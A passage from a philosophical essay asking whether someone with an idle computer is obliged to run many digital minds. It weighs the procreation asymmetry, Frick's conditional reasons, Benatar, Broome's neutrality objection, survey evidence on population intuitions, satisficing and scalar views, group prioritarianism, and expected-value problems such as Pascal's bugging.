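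He explains the other half of the asymmetry by what it takes to break a duty. A duty to relieve suffering requires us to help anyone who is suffering, so we break it only if someone suffers whom we could have helped. There is no such being if the owner leaves her machine idle, but there is one if she starts a mind that can only suffer. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, similarly locates the wrong in an actual person's misery, not in a threat to a possible person.

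Timothy Sprigge made the obvious reply that a happy child has as much reason to be grateful as a miserable one has to complain. Narveson might answer that Ben cannot be *better off* for having been created, because he would otherwise have had no level of welfare. But Frick, following McMahan's later work, notes that a life can be good for someone without being better for him than the alternative. It is good if the good things in it outweigh the bad.

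If the owner never starts Ben, still nobody misses anything. That settles the matter only if morality is entirely about avoiding complaints, which people who accept premise 5 deny. Narveson's opponent J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy ones, and thought a humane and sympathetic person might well agree. Narveson called this preference a matter of taste, and he may be right, but the lack of a complaint doesn't show that he is.

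The explanation also fails with Ann and Ben. If the owner starts Ann, Ann has a good life, and starting Ben instead would not have made Ann's life better. Nobody can complain, so on this explanation the choice is not wrong. Narveson later added a rule that anyone who decides to have a child should have the happier of the children she could have. McMahan replies that nothing in the theory supports this rule, since breaking it is not worse for anyone.

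He also finds the rule incomplete. Planners choosing between two groups of possible people cannot use it to determine which group is happier when one has the greater total happiness and the other has the higher average. The owner faces the same choice if she decides to fill her machine, and the rule does not determine whether she should run a million minimal minds or a thousand humanlike ones.

### Views that count only some beings

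Philosophers have tried to build the asymmetry into person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better or worse only by being so for someone. They restrict whose welfare counts. Frick discusses three such restrictions, which give these verdicts in the owner's case:

| Whose welfare counts | Reason not to start a mind at −5? | Reason to start Ben rather than nobody? | Reason to start Ben rather than Ann? |
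|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible being (the total view) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beings who exist now | No | No | No |
| Beings who ever exist, given what she does | Yes | No | No |
| Beings who will exist whatever she does, plus anyone who would be miserable | Yes | No | No |

Counting only those who exist now is plainly too narrow, since it lets the owner create minds in torment as long as nobody who already exists objects. The last two views imply the asymmetry, but by giving no weight to how good Ben's life would be. On these views, the quality of his life therefore cannot be a reason to prefer him to Ann.

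Counting only the beings who ever exist has a stranger result. Suppose we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If we create J, J's suffering counts and K's doesn't, so we should have created K. By the same reasoning, if we create K, we should have created J. Whichever we choose, the other choice would have been right, even though creating J is clearly less bad.

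Digital minds make these restrictions look even less plausible. With human beings, giving one child a better life is fairly clearly different from having another child instead. But suppose the owner can raise Ann's welfare from 1 to 5 by changing some lines of her program before it first runs. If the result is still Ann, leaving the lines alone deprives her of something, but if the changes are extensive enough to make a different mind, leaving them alone is worse for nobody. It is hard to believe that whether the owner acts wrongly could depend on how many lines she can change before Ann becomes someone else.

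### Frick's conditional reasons

These views differ from the total view about *whose* well-being matters, but Frick thinks they make the same mistake of treating well-being as something to promote, so that we should make more of it exist. Most values don't work like this. Justice matters, but nobody thinks we should create people so that they can treat one another justly. We have a reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but no reason to make one merely because we could keep it. Narveson had already used the same comparison, asking whether someone who believes in keeping promises must make as many as possible.

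Frick argues that our reasons to benefit someone are conditional on her existence, just as our reasons to keep a promise are conditional on having made it. In his view, people's well-being matters only because people themselves matter. A person matters because she has moral status, which depends on her properties, such as the capacity to have reasons and choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So if the owner leaves her machine idle, Ben isn't happy, but there is nobody whose moral status could make this a matter of concern. If there had been a moral reason to start him, failing to act on it would have been a matter of concern, so Frick concludes that there was no such reason.

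This account is appealing partly because it gives the minds priority over the total good in their lives. An owner who fills her machine with copies to raise that total seems to value the minds only as containers for that good.

The argument so far explains only why the owner need not start Ben. To explain why we have reason not to create a mind that can only suffer, Frick proposes that we have reason to ensure that *if* we create someone, her life goes well. We satisfy this principle by leaving the machine idle or by running Ben, but not by creating a mind that can only suffer. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, call the principle "wide-scope" because the reason applies to the whole conditional, and Frick combines it with two rules of inference. They criticise the account but consider it more plausible than previous ones.

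To deal with Ann and Ben, Frick adds a selection requirement. Roughly, if we are going to create one being or another, we should create the one whose life can go better. The owner may therefore start neither mind, but if she starts one, it should be Ben. Most people wanted both of these results, and the person-affecting views in the table do not provide both.

It is less clear that the argument for conditional reasons succeeds. Aaron (2022) argues that even if we act beneficently for people's sake, it does not follow that there is no reason to create happy people. The forum post *Against Conditional Beneficence* also argues that Frick runs two distinctions together. Whether we act for a being's sake or for the sake of a better world does seem to be a separate question from whether we can have the reason before the being exists. The owner could think about what Ben's life would be like for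 him, and start him because she wanted him to have that life. Ben would then exist and have moral status, and she would have acted for his sake.

The comparison with promises may also be misleading. When I keep a promise, I give you something I owe you only because I promised it. Ben's enjoyment would be good for him whether or not anyone owed it to him. If lives were like promises, a good life would be no better than no life, just as a kept promise is no better than one never made. Only the ways a life goes badly would count, and since nearly every life goes badly in some respects, we might then wonder whether anyone should create one.

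### Benatar's argument that existence is a harm

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, at least for beings like us. If someone exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing, with no advantage on the other side to offset it.

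Critics object that if the absence of pain can be good even when nobody exists to benefit from it, the absence of pleasure should be bad even when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar replies that his claims about value explain other things we believe. We may regret having a child who suffers, for that child's sake, but we never regret not having a child for the sake of the child who would have existed. It saddens us that people on a distant island suffer, but not that an uninhabited island has no happy people on it.

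We could explain these judgements less drastically. If, as Frick thinks, we have reason to benefit people only if they exist, then we have no reason to regret that an island is empty, and it doesn't follow that every birth is a harm. Benatar also counts the procreation asymmetry among the beliefs his theory explains, so he can't use the theory as independent support for it.

Suppose Ann's life would contain 3 units of pleasure and 2 of pain, and Ben's 8 of pleasure and 3 of pain. On Benatar's view, both are worse off than if they had never existed. If we measured the harm by pain alone, creating Ben would be the greater harm, and the owner would have a reason to prefer creating Ann. Benatar doesn't have to measure harm this way, but when he compares existing with never existing, he doesn't count Ben's extra pleasure in Ben's favour.

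The argument also applies less well to digital minds than to people. Human lives always contain some pain, but an engineer might build a minimal mind that felt only mild pleasure for as long as it ran. Not creating it would prevent no pain. Benatar's four claims imply that creating a million of these minds would harm none of them, so the owner would be free to create them or not, but the claims still give her no reason to create any.

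### Reasons that permit without requiring

Anyone who accepts the strict asymmetry needs a way to avoid Benatar's conclusion about minds that do feel some pain. The same difficulty arises with large groups, such as the million good lives and one bad one in each of Sikora's machines. If the bad life is a reason not to run the machine and the good lives are no reason to run it, the owner should leave it off. Nils Holtug has argued that the asymmetry would also favour letting humanity die out, since some future people are sure to be miserable.

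Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, avoids this by distinguishing two kinds of reason. The suffering in a life gives us a *requiring* reason not to create it, which can make creating it wrong. The happiness gives us only a *permitting* reason, which can make creating it permissible but never required. Ben's 3 units of pain would count against starting him, and his 8 units of pleasure could make it permissible anyway, but the owner wouldn't have to start him. Pummer says the view also solves the non-identity problem and can require us to give future people a higher quality of life.

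This comes very close to what many people would say about the owner. But we can be required, not just permitted, to make someone happier if they already exist. If Ann were already running and the owner could double her pleasure without sacrificing anything, the owner surely should. A defender of Pummer's view has to explain why the prospect of the same pleasure doesn't require the owner to create a new mind, and may have to give an answer like Frick's.

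### Broome's objection to neutrality

The asymmetry is harder to maintain as a claim about value. Frick quotes John Broome, who still felt drawn to neutrality about new people after arguing against it for almost fifteen years. Broome says that when we decide how much to spend on safer roads, we count the good of the lives we save and ignore the descendants those people will have, even though the descendants' total well-being will generally be much greater.

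His main objection is greedy neutrality, in which supposedly neutral additions cancel out real goods and harms, and it doesn't depend on critical levels. Suppose Carl is already running, and the owner can produce any of these outcomes:

| Outcome | Carl | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl alone | 10 | – | 10 |
| Ben does poorly | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Ben does well | 8 | 5 | 13 |

If adding a good life is neutral, the second outcome is not worse than the first, because it adds Ben without affecting Carl. The third is better than the second, because the same two people have more welfare and less inequality. If the first were better than the third, it would also be better than the second, which we have just denied. So the third is not worse than the first, even though it differs only in that Carl loses 2 units and Ben exists. The neutrality of adding a good life therefore has the odd implication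 that Carl's loss, which is bad, and Ben's existence, which is neutral, are together not bad.

Gains can be cancelled out in the same way. Suppose adding Ben at 5 while Carl stays at 10 is not better than keeping Carl at 10 without adding Ben. Raising Carl to 12 and adding Ben at 1 is worse than adding Ben at 5 with Carl at 10, because the total is 13 instead of 15 and there is more inequality. So it can't be better than keeping Carl at 10 without Ben, even though Carl gains 2 units and Ben has a good life.

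One reply keeps the asymmetry as a claim about reasons but drops it as a claim about value. The owner then has a reason not to take 2 units from Carl and no reason to create Ben, so she knows what to do even if neither outcome is better. This answers the objection as it applies to premise 5, but leaves open whether, as premise 4 implies, the world would be better with Ben in it.

Frick instead derives claims about value from claims about reasons, and holds that how two options compare can depend on which others are available. If the owner can only leave Carl alone or add Ben at 1, she may do either. If she can also add Ben at 5 by taking 2 units from Carl, adding Ben at 1 begins to look unfair to him, so an option she doesn't choose can affect whether another is acceptable.

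Anyone who accepts both judgements about Ann and Ben has already accepted this, odd as it sounds. On those judgements, starting Ann is fine when the only alternative is an idle machine, but wrong when the owner could just as easily start Ben. People who reject premise 5 should therefore expect to give up this principle, which most theories of rational choice assume. Those who accept premise 5 can keep the principle, but they must say that an owner who leaves her machine idle is ignoring a reason to start a mind.

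### Saving a mind that is already running

Suppose Ann is running, and will stop tonight unless the owner gives her one more unit of power. The same unit could start Ben instead. Ann would gain 1 unit of welfare by continuing, while Ben's whole life would be worth 5. On the total view, the owner should start Ben and let Ann stop. But few of us would let a patient die in order to spend the money on fertility treatment that would produce someone with a longer life ahead.

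McMahan explains how a person-affecting view can distinguish the two cases. Death is normally worse for a person than continuing to live, even though being dead is not a state in which she is badly off. But there is nobody for whom never being conceived is worse. Frick's account also distinguishes the cases, because our reasons to benefit Ann depend on her existing, and she already exists.

Not every person-affecting view makes this distinction. McMahan describes a broad version, on which an act can be worse for people merely because another act would have created people and been good for them. If being created benefits someone by the whole welfare of her life, this version always agrees with the total view. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* takes a middle position, accepting that we can have reasons to create well-being but holding that the reason to provide a given amount is sometimes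 stronger when failing to provide it would be worse for someone.

The difference between saving someone and creating someone is usually clear for human beings, but less clear for digital minds. Suppose the owner runs Ann for one second, then pauses her and stores her state in a file. Ann has existed, so resuming her looks like saving her. Another file holds Ben's starting state, which has never been run, so running it would create him. The two files might be almost the same size and equally easy to run, yet on these views the owner could have a strong reason to run Ann's and no reason to run Ben's.

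She could also easily give a million minds a claim on her by running each for a second and then pausing it. If each now has a claim to continue, she has something close to the duty that premise 5 was meant to establish. It would be better not to start them. McMahan reports a fitting comparison from Gregory Kavka, that someone who has made one promise and can keep only one should not make any more.

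The line between saving a mind and creating one would be less sharp if the strength of a mind's claim to continue depended on how closely it was tied to its future. An adult's memories and plans tie her to the person she will be next year. A mind that has run for one second has almost no memories or plans, so resuming it would be only slightly more urgent than starting a new one. The difference would grow as the mind lived. That seems right, but it means the difference might stay small for a minimal mind, which might never have many memories or plans.

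If the owner erases Ann's saved state but keeps Ann's program and a record of her inputs, the owner could still run everything again and reproduce Ann's life up to the pause. This might bring Ann back, or it might create a duplicate, in which case erasing the state ended Ann's life for good. Someone who thinks we have reasons to save minds but not to create them has to know which it would do. On the total view, all that matters is how much good life the machine goes on to produce.

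### How many people accept the asymmetry

Philosophers often treat the asymmetry as common sense. The economist Dean Spears tested this in 2019 by describing a couple who were deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that the chance of a life full of suffering and the chance of a life full of happiness were both morally relevant. Only 15% thought the suffering was relevant and the happiness wasn't.

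Besides that result, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine original experiments with 5,776 participants in all. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. Participants thus judged that the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

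A second experiment, with 369 participants, varied the size of the existing population. Participants could answer that the question made no sense to them, but hardly any did. In an empty world, the happy person was rated 5.64 and the unhappy one 2.38. In a world with ten billion neutral people, the ratings were 4.74 and 3.14. Both effects were weaker in the populated world, but the unhappy person did not count for significantly more than the happy one in either world.

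These results surprised Caviola and colleagues, because their earlier experiments had found that people give suffering extra weight. In one experiment, 278 participants accepted that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. Some were asked what proportion of a population must be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, and their average answer was about 62%. The rest were asked what proportion of the time people must be happy for their lives to be good overall, and their average was about 60%. The most common answer in both groups was 51%. Perhaps people think about adding one person differently from how they judge a whole population.

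The experiments are weaker evidence for premise 5 than they first appear. Participants judged which world was better, not what anyone had reason to do, so their answers bear more directly on premise 4. The happy person added to the world was also at +100 on a scale from −100 to +100, where +100 meant the best bliss imaginable. People who think adding someone like that makes the world better might be indifferent to adding a mind at +1. Spears asked about a decision, which is more relevant to premise 5, but thinking that a child's happiness matters to the decision is much weaker than thinking that the couple must have the child.

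Stijn Bruers, reviewing the paper in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence that people's judgements are symmetrical. He expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose from, and thinks they may support the asymmetry more where it would avoid a repugnant conclusion. Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, calls the research a strong start that needs further work.

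Other answers suggest that people would not welcome the duty itself. In another of the experiments, 789 participants compared civilisations of different sizes. They preferred ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but they preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages. Some still mentioned crowding in their comments, so the preference for the smaller population may not have been only about numbers.

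People also seem more cautious when they imagine creating a world themselves. According to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns against suffering, Caviola and colleagues also asked people what ratio of happy to unhappy lives would make them willing to press a button that created a new world. On average, they wanted about a hundred happy lives for each unhappy one. This asymmetry is much stronger than the one in the ratings. But it concerns worlds in which somebody suffers, so it is little evidence of whether the same people would feel obliged to press a button that created only contented minds.

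## Whether the best outcome is morally required

If premise 6 is false, the owner does not act wrongly by leaving her machine idle, even if the first five premises are true.

How plausible it is to reject premise 6 depends on who would pay for the minds. In the original example, nobody does. Suppose instead that the owner would lose 10 units of welfare, because she would have to spend a few evenings maintaining the machine. Or suppose, as in an earlier example, that its power comes from a hospital whose patients would lose 900,000 units in total. Running the million minimal minds would then improve the world by 1,000,000 units in the first case, 999,990 in the second and 100,000 in the third. The main views give these verdicts:

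| View | Nobody pays | The owner loses 10 | Patients lose 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | She must run them | She must run them | She must run them |
| Satisficing | Depends on what is good enough | Depends on what is good enough | Depends on what is good enough |
| Scalar | Better, but no duty | Better, but no duty | Better, but no duty |
| Permission to favour her own projects | She must run them | She must, unless her own welfare has enormous extra weight | She must run them |
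| The same permission, with limits on means | She must run them | She must, unless her own welfare has enormous extra weight | She must not run them |

### The best, the good enough and the better

Premise 6 is the maximising view, and it makes no exception for the hospital.

Chappell (2020), in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, compares the view that we must bring about the best outcome with two others. On satisficing views, we may bring about any outcome that is good enough. On scalar views, there are no moral requirements, and acts are only better or worse than their alternatives.

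If an improvement of 400,000 units is good enough, and running the minds makes nobody worse off, the owner may run 400,000 minimal minds and leave the rest of her machine idle. But a satisficer could apply the threshold to the world as a whole. If billions of people already have good lives, the world might be good enough before she does anything, and she would have no duty to run any minds.

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of satisficing permits people to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a worse one. Suppose a timer will start the million minds at midnight, and its owner resets it to start only 400,000. If 400,000 is good enough, satisficing permits this even if she has no reason to do it. Resetting the timer would be monstrous if it controlled medicine for a million patients, but few of us would be as shocked if it only started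 new minds. Satisficing still faces the objection, because it is supposed to apply to patients too. But the difference in our reactions suggests that we doubt premise 5 and don't think of starting a mind as we think of saving one.

In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell tries to avoid the problem by limiting how much effort morality can demand, rather than how much good. We must do as much good as we can with the effort we make, but we need not make more than a certain amount of effort. Starting a million minds takes no more effort than starting ten, since either takes one press of a button. So if nobody would be made worse off, the owner must start the full million, just as on the maximising view. If she would lose her evenings, whether she must start them depends on how much willpower it would take to give those evenings up. This makes morality less demanding only for people who find it hard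 to do good.

A scalar consequentialist rejects premise 6. *The Scalar Approach to Consequentialism* argues that any threshold for rightness is arbitrary, even one set at the best outcome, and that our reason to choose one option over another is as strong as the difference in goodness between them. On this view, the owner does nothing wrong by leaving her machine idle. But her reason to run the minimal minds is twice as strong as her reason to run the humanlike ones, and she still has more reason to take the hospital's power than to leave it alone. Someone who finds the duty absurd because the minds seem so unimportant will find these conclusions nearly as absurd.

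Chappell thinks we can combine the three views by saying that we have most reason to do what is best, are obliged only to do enough, and have reasons that vary in strength. An owner who keeps her evenings for herself might then violate no obligation, even though she fails to do what she has most reason to do.

### Projects of one's own

Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, defends a permission to give our own projects and interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. In a simple version, the owner multiplies her own losses by some number M, and may refuse to do what is best if:

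M × her loss ≥ the good she would otherwise do

If she loses 10 units and the minds gain 1,000,000, she is excused only if M is at least 100,000. If M were 100, she would be excused only if she lost at least 10,000 units by running the machine, twenty times the welfare of an entire humanlike life in the example.

This gets worse if someone offers her a second machine on the same terms, then a third, and so on. After a thousand machines, she has lost 10,000 units and there are a billion minds. Her loss is now very large, but the good she has done has grown in proportion, so if M is 100, she must go on. The permission was supposed to protect her life from the demands of morality, but it gives little protection when creating each mind requires a small enough sacrifice. A limit on the total sacrifice that morality can demand, however much good a further sacrifice would do, would protect her better.

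Neither kind of permission protects the patients, since the owner loses nothing when the hospital loses power. Protecting them requires limits on the means she may use. Cummiskey (2020) explains in *Consequentialism* that if an act is right whenever it promotes the good, no act is wrong as a matter of principle alone. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves. If the patients have a right to the power, the owner may not take it for a net gain of 100,000. According to Shulman and Bostrom, deontologists often think that giving away our own possessions goes beyond duty and that giving away other people's is wrong.

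If creating the minds burdens nobody, however, the owner can't object that it requires a sacrifice or violates anyone's rights. If she could save a stranger's life by pressing a button, without burdening anyone, almost everyone would think she had to press it. Someone who accepts that the good in a possible life is an equally strong reason to create it should also think she has to use her machine. It is hard to reject premise 6 in this case without also doubting premise 5.

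One might reply that creating minds always places some burden on their creator. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that we probably owe more to minds we create than to human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. The owner of a million minimal minds might have to keep them running, protect them from faults and give up any other use for her machine. That would be a real burden, though its size depends on how long the minds live and whether they object to being switched off.

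### Agar on beings with stronger claims than ours

Creating as many minds as possible might also burden everyone else. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that we should not create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons like us. They would be morally needy, because their needs would take precedence over ours. Since we have no obligation to create them, we can avoid having to meet those needs by not creating them.

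Agar doesn't assume that post-persons would be cruel. He thinks they would treat us exactly as we deserved, and that any complaint we had would be against the people who created them. He argues that we may sometimes sacrifice persons to prevent a disaster, such as a few workers at a nuclear plant whose deaths would save a town. We normally may not sacrifice persons to give others a great benefit, as in a lethal medical experiment. But Agar suggests that this may be true only because nobody has a higher moral status than we do. We experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and a monkey with Parkinson's disease would not receive those treatments until every human patient had. If post-persons existed, we might be in the monkeys' position.

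Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that the monkeys are a poor guide, because people often mistreat animals and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He adds that even if post-persons left us worse off, the value of their lives might outweigh our loss. He imagines a godlike observer of a world with all the animals now alive but no people. Creating people would make life worse for the other animals, but it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’? (2013)* also objects that Agar's argument is biased in favour of existing persons.

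Douglas's example assumes that the good in new lives can be a reason to create them, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects premise 5. It also shows only that creating post-persons could be justified, so the observer might be free to leave the animals as they are.

Agar's argument doesn't apply to minimal minds in the same way, since nobody thinks they would have a higher moral status than we do. If that kind of superiority is all that could justify sacrificing us, creating them wouldn't put us at risk. But minimal minds could still displace us by their numbers. Suppose a million people share a fund that pays each of them 1 unit of income, and a person needs half a unit to survive. If nine million minimal minds receive equal shares, everyone gets a tenth of a unit, which might support the minds comfortably but would leave the people to starve. Shulman and Bostrom note that dividing the money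 so that everyone benefits equally would not help, because most of it would still go to the minds that are cheapest to support. Those minds might also outvote us on how to divide it.

This is a good reason not to create minds whose claims we can't meet, but it doesn't apply to a machine that shares nothing with the rest of the world.

### Hong's group prioritarianism

Agar accepts that the claims of new beings could outweigh ours. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to show that the best outcome would not involve replacing humanity. He assumes consequentialism, so he changes the ranking of outcomes rather than rejecting premise 6.

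He begins with a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, on which it is always better to replace one happy human being with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. If we apply it repeatedly, nobody human remains. The total and average views both accept the principle, and so does the usual form of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of those who are worse off. Hong gives extra weight to worse-off *groups*:

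Value = g(welfare of the super-beneficiaries) + g(welfare of humans)

The function g rises ever more slowly, so each further unit of welfare in a group adds less value than the last. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and g is the square root. The best division then gives about 99.9% of resources to the super-beneficiaries and 0.1% to humans. If g is the logarithm, the best division gives each group half, because the super-beneficiaries' greater efficiency adds the same constant to the value of every division.

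We can apply the square-root version to the owner's machine if we suppose that both kinds of mind already exist as groups and ignore their members elsewhere. Minimal minds are twice as efficient as humanlike ones, so they should have two thirds of the capacity. The machine would then hold about 667,000 minimal minds and 333 humanlike minds, worth about 1,225 in total, compared with 1,000 if it held only minimal minds.

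However, if a new group could make the world better just by existing, we could improve the world by oppressing people. Hong imagines a group with 1,000 units of welfare that begins to oppress its bald members very slightly, which splits it into two groups with about 500 units each. If each group's value is the square root of its welfare, the value of the world rises from about 32 to about 45. To avoid this, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which we cannot compare populations that contain different groups. Creating the first super-beneficiaries would then make the world neither better nor worse. But once they existed, it would be worse for humanity to die out than for both groups to survive.

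The principle blocks a duty to create the first minimal mind, but it seems much less able to block a duty to create more. Once one such mind exists anywhere, its group exists too, and adding members to the group can make the world better. Since Hong assumes consequentialism, an owner with free power and no better use for it might have to fill her machine with minimal minds just because someone else had run one. The principle also implies that oppressing bald people in Hong's example would not make the world *worse*, which he admits is unsavoury.

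Another objection is that the view's implications depend on how we divide minds into groups. If each mind is its own group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds belong to one group, it favours replacement again. Hong thinks we should decide which groups matter partly by asking which distributions of resources seem right, but then the theory can't do much to support our judgement that humanity should survive.

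He also considers a small group of royalty and a vast group of people whose lives are barely worth living. If g levels off quickly enough, it is better to add one more royal with a merely acceptable life than to double the welfare of everyone in the vast group. He could avoid this result by choosing the square root or the logarithm for g, since neither levels off that quickly. But the result shows how little a minimal mind's welfare might count just because there were so many others like it.

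### Conklin and the loss of a great future

In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) accepts that we might have some duty to create super-beneficiaries but thinks that other duties override it. Conklin first suggests that no such duty arises on a roughly Kantian view, which concerns the well-being of rational beings who exist or will exist. On a utilitarian view, the duty arises easily. Conklin then borrows an argument from anti-natalism, the position that people should have fewer children or none. On the version Conklin has in mind, people should have fewer for now because climate change threatens humanity's survival.

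Conklin argues that the same reasoning applies to super-beneficiaries. Their hardware would need rare metals, wear out quickly and use a lot of energy. People could live on renewable resources if there were few enough of us, but digital minds would eventually use up materials they can't do without, since recycling would recover too little. They would also add to climate change, whose floods and fires would threaten the computers they ran on. A duty to create more and more of them would therefore endanger both them and us.

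This is a strong argument against creating them as fast as possible with today's technology, but it is less convincing against creating any at all. Metals that run out in a thousand years could support many good lives before then, and on the total view those lives would still count after they ended. A utilitarian would also include the damage when deciding how many minds to create. The argument also doesn't apply to using a machine that already exists and runs on clean power.

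Shulman and Bostrom say that, on many views that place great value on new good lives, failing to create any super-beneficiaries would count as an existential catastrophe, because the future would be so much less valuable than it could have been. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, discusses a similar disagreement about human extinction. On "further-loss" views, extinction is bad partly because of the future it prevents, whereas on "equivalence" views it is bad only if the way it comes about is bad. Someone who holds an equivalence view will probably see no catastrophe in a universe where people live well and never build digital minds.

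The word "catastrophe" matters because, in Agar's examples, we may sacrifice people to prevent a disaster but not to secure a benefit. If failing to create trillions of happy minds is a disaster, we might have to give up a great deal to avoid it. If it is only a missed opportunity, rights and permissions have much more force. I think "missed opportunity" is the more natural description, since nobody would suffer from it, though anyone who fully accepts premise 5 will find that unconvincing. But even if it would be a catastrophe never to create these minds, we could wait. Conklin allows that the duty not to create super-beneficiaries may be temporary, and a century's delay would lose only a small part of a very long future.

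### Partiality, prejudice and equal status

Some of these arguments put human beings first, which one could defend as ordinary partiality. Parents favour their own children, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that states give more help to their citizens than to poorer foreigners. But they also warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals. If we may favour those close to us, we might also have to favour an artificial assistant we work with every day over a human stranger on the other side of the world.

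Two principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky help to distinguish partiality from prejudice. Both concern pairs of beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

- Substrate non-discrimination: if the two differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

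So if the owner ran an exact emulation of a person, she could not treat it worse just because it was made of silicon or because she had copied it. But a minimal mind is not functionally identical to a human being, so neither principle gives it the same moral status as a human. The principles do imply that a minimal mind in a computer has the same status as one made of living cells, if the two function alike and have the same experiences. It would be prejudice to give a human being more weight because her body is made of cells, but not necessarily because she can love or make plans.

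Neither principle requires anyone to create a mind. Each compares one being with another, and an idle machine contains no being to compare. We think a child conceived in a laboratory has the same moral status as any other child, but it doesn't follow that we should conceive more children in laboratories. The principles could, however, extend a duty to create minds if we already had one. If we had to create human beings for the sake of the good in their lives, it would be hard to explain why we could ignore equally good lives in computers.

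They don't rule out limits on reproduction either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child before making it. If people could copy themselves, governments might also make them share a single vote with their copies. Since we could accept such rules for humans, we may be able to accept similar rules for digital minds without discriminating.

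Equal treatment can be a reason to create fewer minds. The more seriously the owner takes her minds' claims, the more she has to be able to provide before she starts them. If she could ignore them once they were running, she could make another million without giving anything up.

### Creating some minds without maximising their number

Rejecting premise 6 might leave a smaller duty in place. A satisficer who requires an improvement of 400,000 units can require the owner to run some minds when nobody pays, without requiring her to fill her machine. On a view that limits the total sacrifice morality can demand, she must keep creating minds until she reaches that limit, and may then stop even if another machine is available. Scheffler's permission has a similar effect if each further machine costs her more than the last, because M times the cost of the next machine will eventually exceed the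 good it would do.

Shulman and Bostrom mention a version of the procreation asymmetry that sets a different limit. On this version, we must ensure that the future's total welfare is above zero, but we have no reason to fill the future with as much happiness as possible. Suppose the future will otherwise contain only ten minds in torment, each with a welfare of −100. Adding just over a thousand minimal minds, each with a welfare of 1, would bring the total above zero and fulfill the duty. This is a strange response to suffering, since the new minds would do nothing for the ten in torment. If the owner could relieve those ten instead, she surely should.

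None of these views requires that the minds be minimal. An improvement of 400,000 units takes 400,000 minimal minds or 800 humanlike ones, and the machine could run either group. An owner with a duty to create some minds could therefore fulfil it without running a minimal one.

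## Deciding while unsure what the minds feel and which ethics is right

Suppose the owner thinks that each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. She should then be about 26% confident that all six are true. People act on much lower probabilities when they insure their homes against fire. If her power is free and the machine is idle, a one-in-four chance of doing something important might be enough reason to act.

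Whether it is enough depends on what happens if a premise is false. If extra copies add nothing, running a million of them does no harm, but if she is wrong about premise 1 because minds of this kind suffer, she will have created a million bad lives. So she has to consider how good or bad each possible result would be, as well as how likely it is. The usual method is to calculate the expected value of the choice by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

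### A trillion programs that probably feel nothing

Maximizing expected value can lead to strange choices when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous number. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for ten dollars and promises to bring you more tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he promises larger and larger sums. If the sums grow fast enough compared with your doubts, handing over the money eventually has a higher expected value than refusing.

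Sebo calls a similar problem "Pascal's bugging". In his version, the beings exist but are so simple that they almost certainly feel nothing. He suggests nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each, as good candidates. If there are enough of them, their expected welfare can exceed that of any human population.

In the owner's case, suppose a program is so simple that a trillion copies fit into her machine. It has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, and its welfare is 1 if it is. The expected welfare of the trillion copies is:

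1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000

Even if she is certain that the thousand humanlike minds are sentient, their total expected welfare is 500,000, so maximising expected value means running the trillion programs.

This does not help the case for minimal minds. The programs are far too simple to be sapient, and a million minimal minds match their expected welfare only if the owner is sure that minimal minds are sentient. If she has any doubt, the programs have higher expected welfare. The same reasoning would favour something even simpler, as long as the number of copies rose faster than the chance of sentience fell.

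The programs are all identical, so presumably either all of them feel something or none do. The expected total of 1,000,000 therefore does not mean that about a million of them are sentient, and the owner would almost certainly achieve nothing.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept Pascal's bugging in theory, for much the same reasons as the rebugnant conclusion. He suggests that in practice, the chance of sentience and the amount of welfare might be so low that larger beings still have more expected welfare. That seems right, but the result depends heavily on the chance of sentience. If it were one in a billion, the trillion programs would have an expected welfare of 1,000, and the humanlike minds would be much better. We have no evidence about which of these chances is closer to the truth.

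### What it costs to resist

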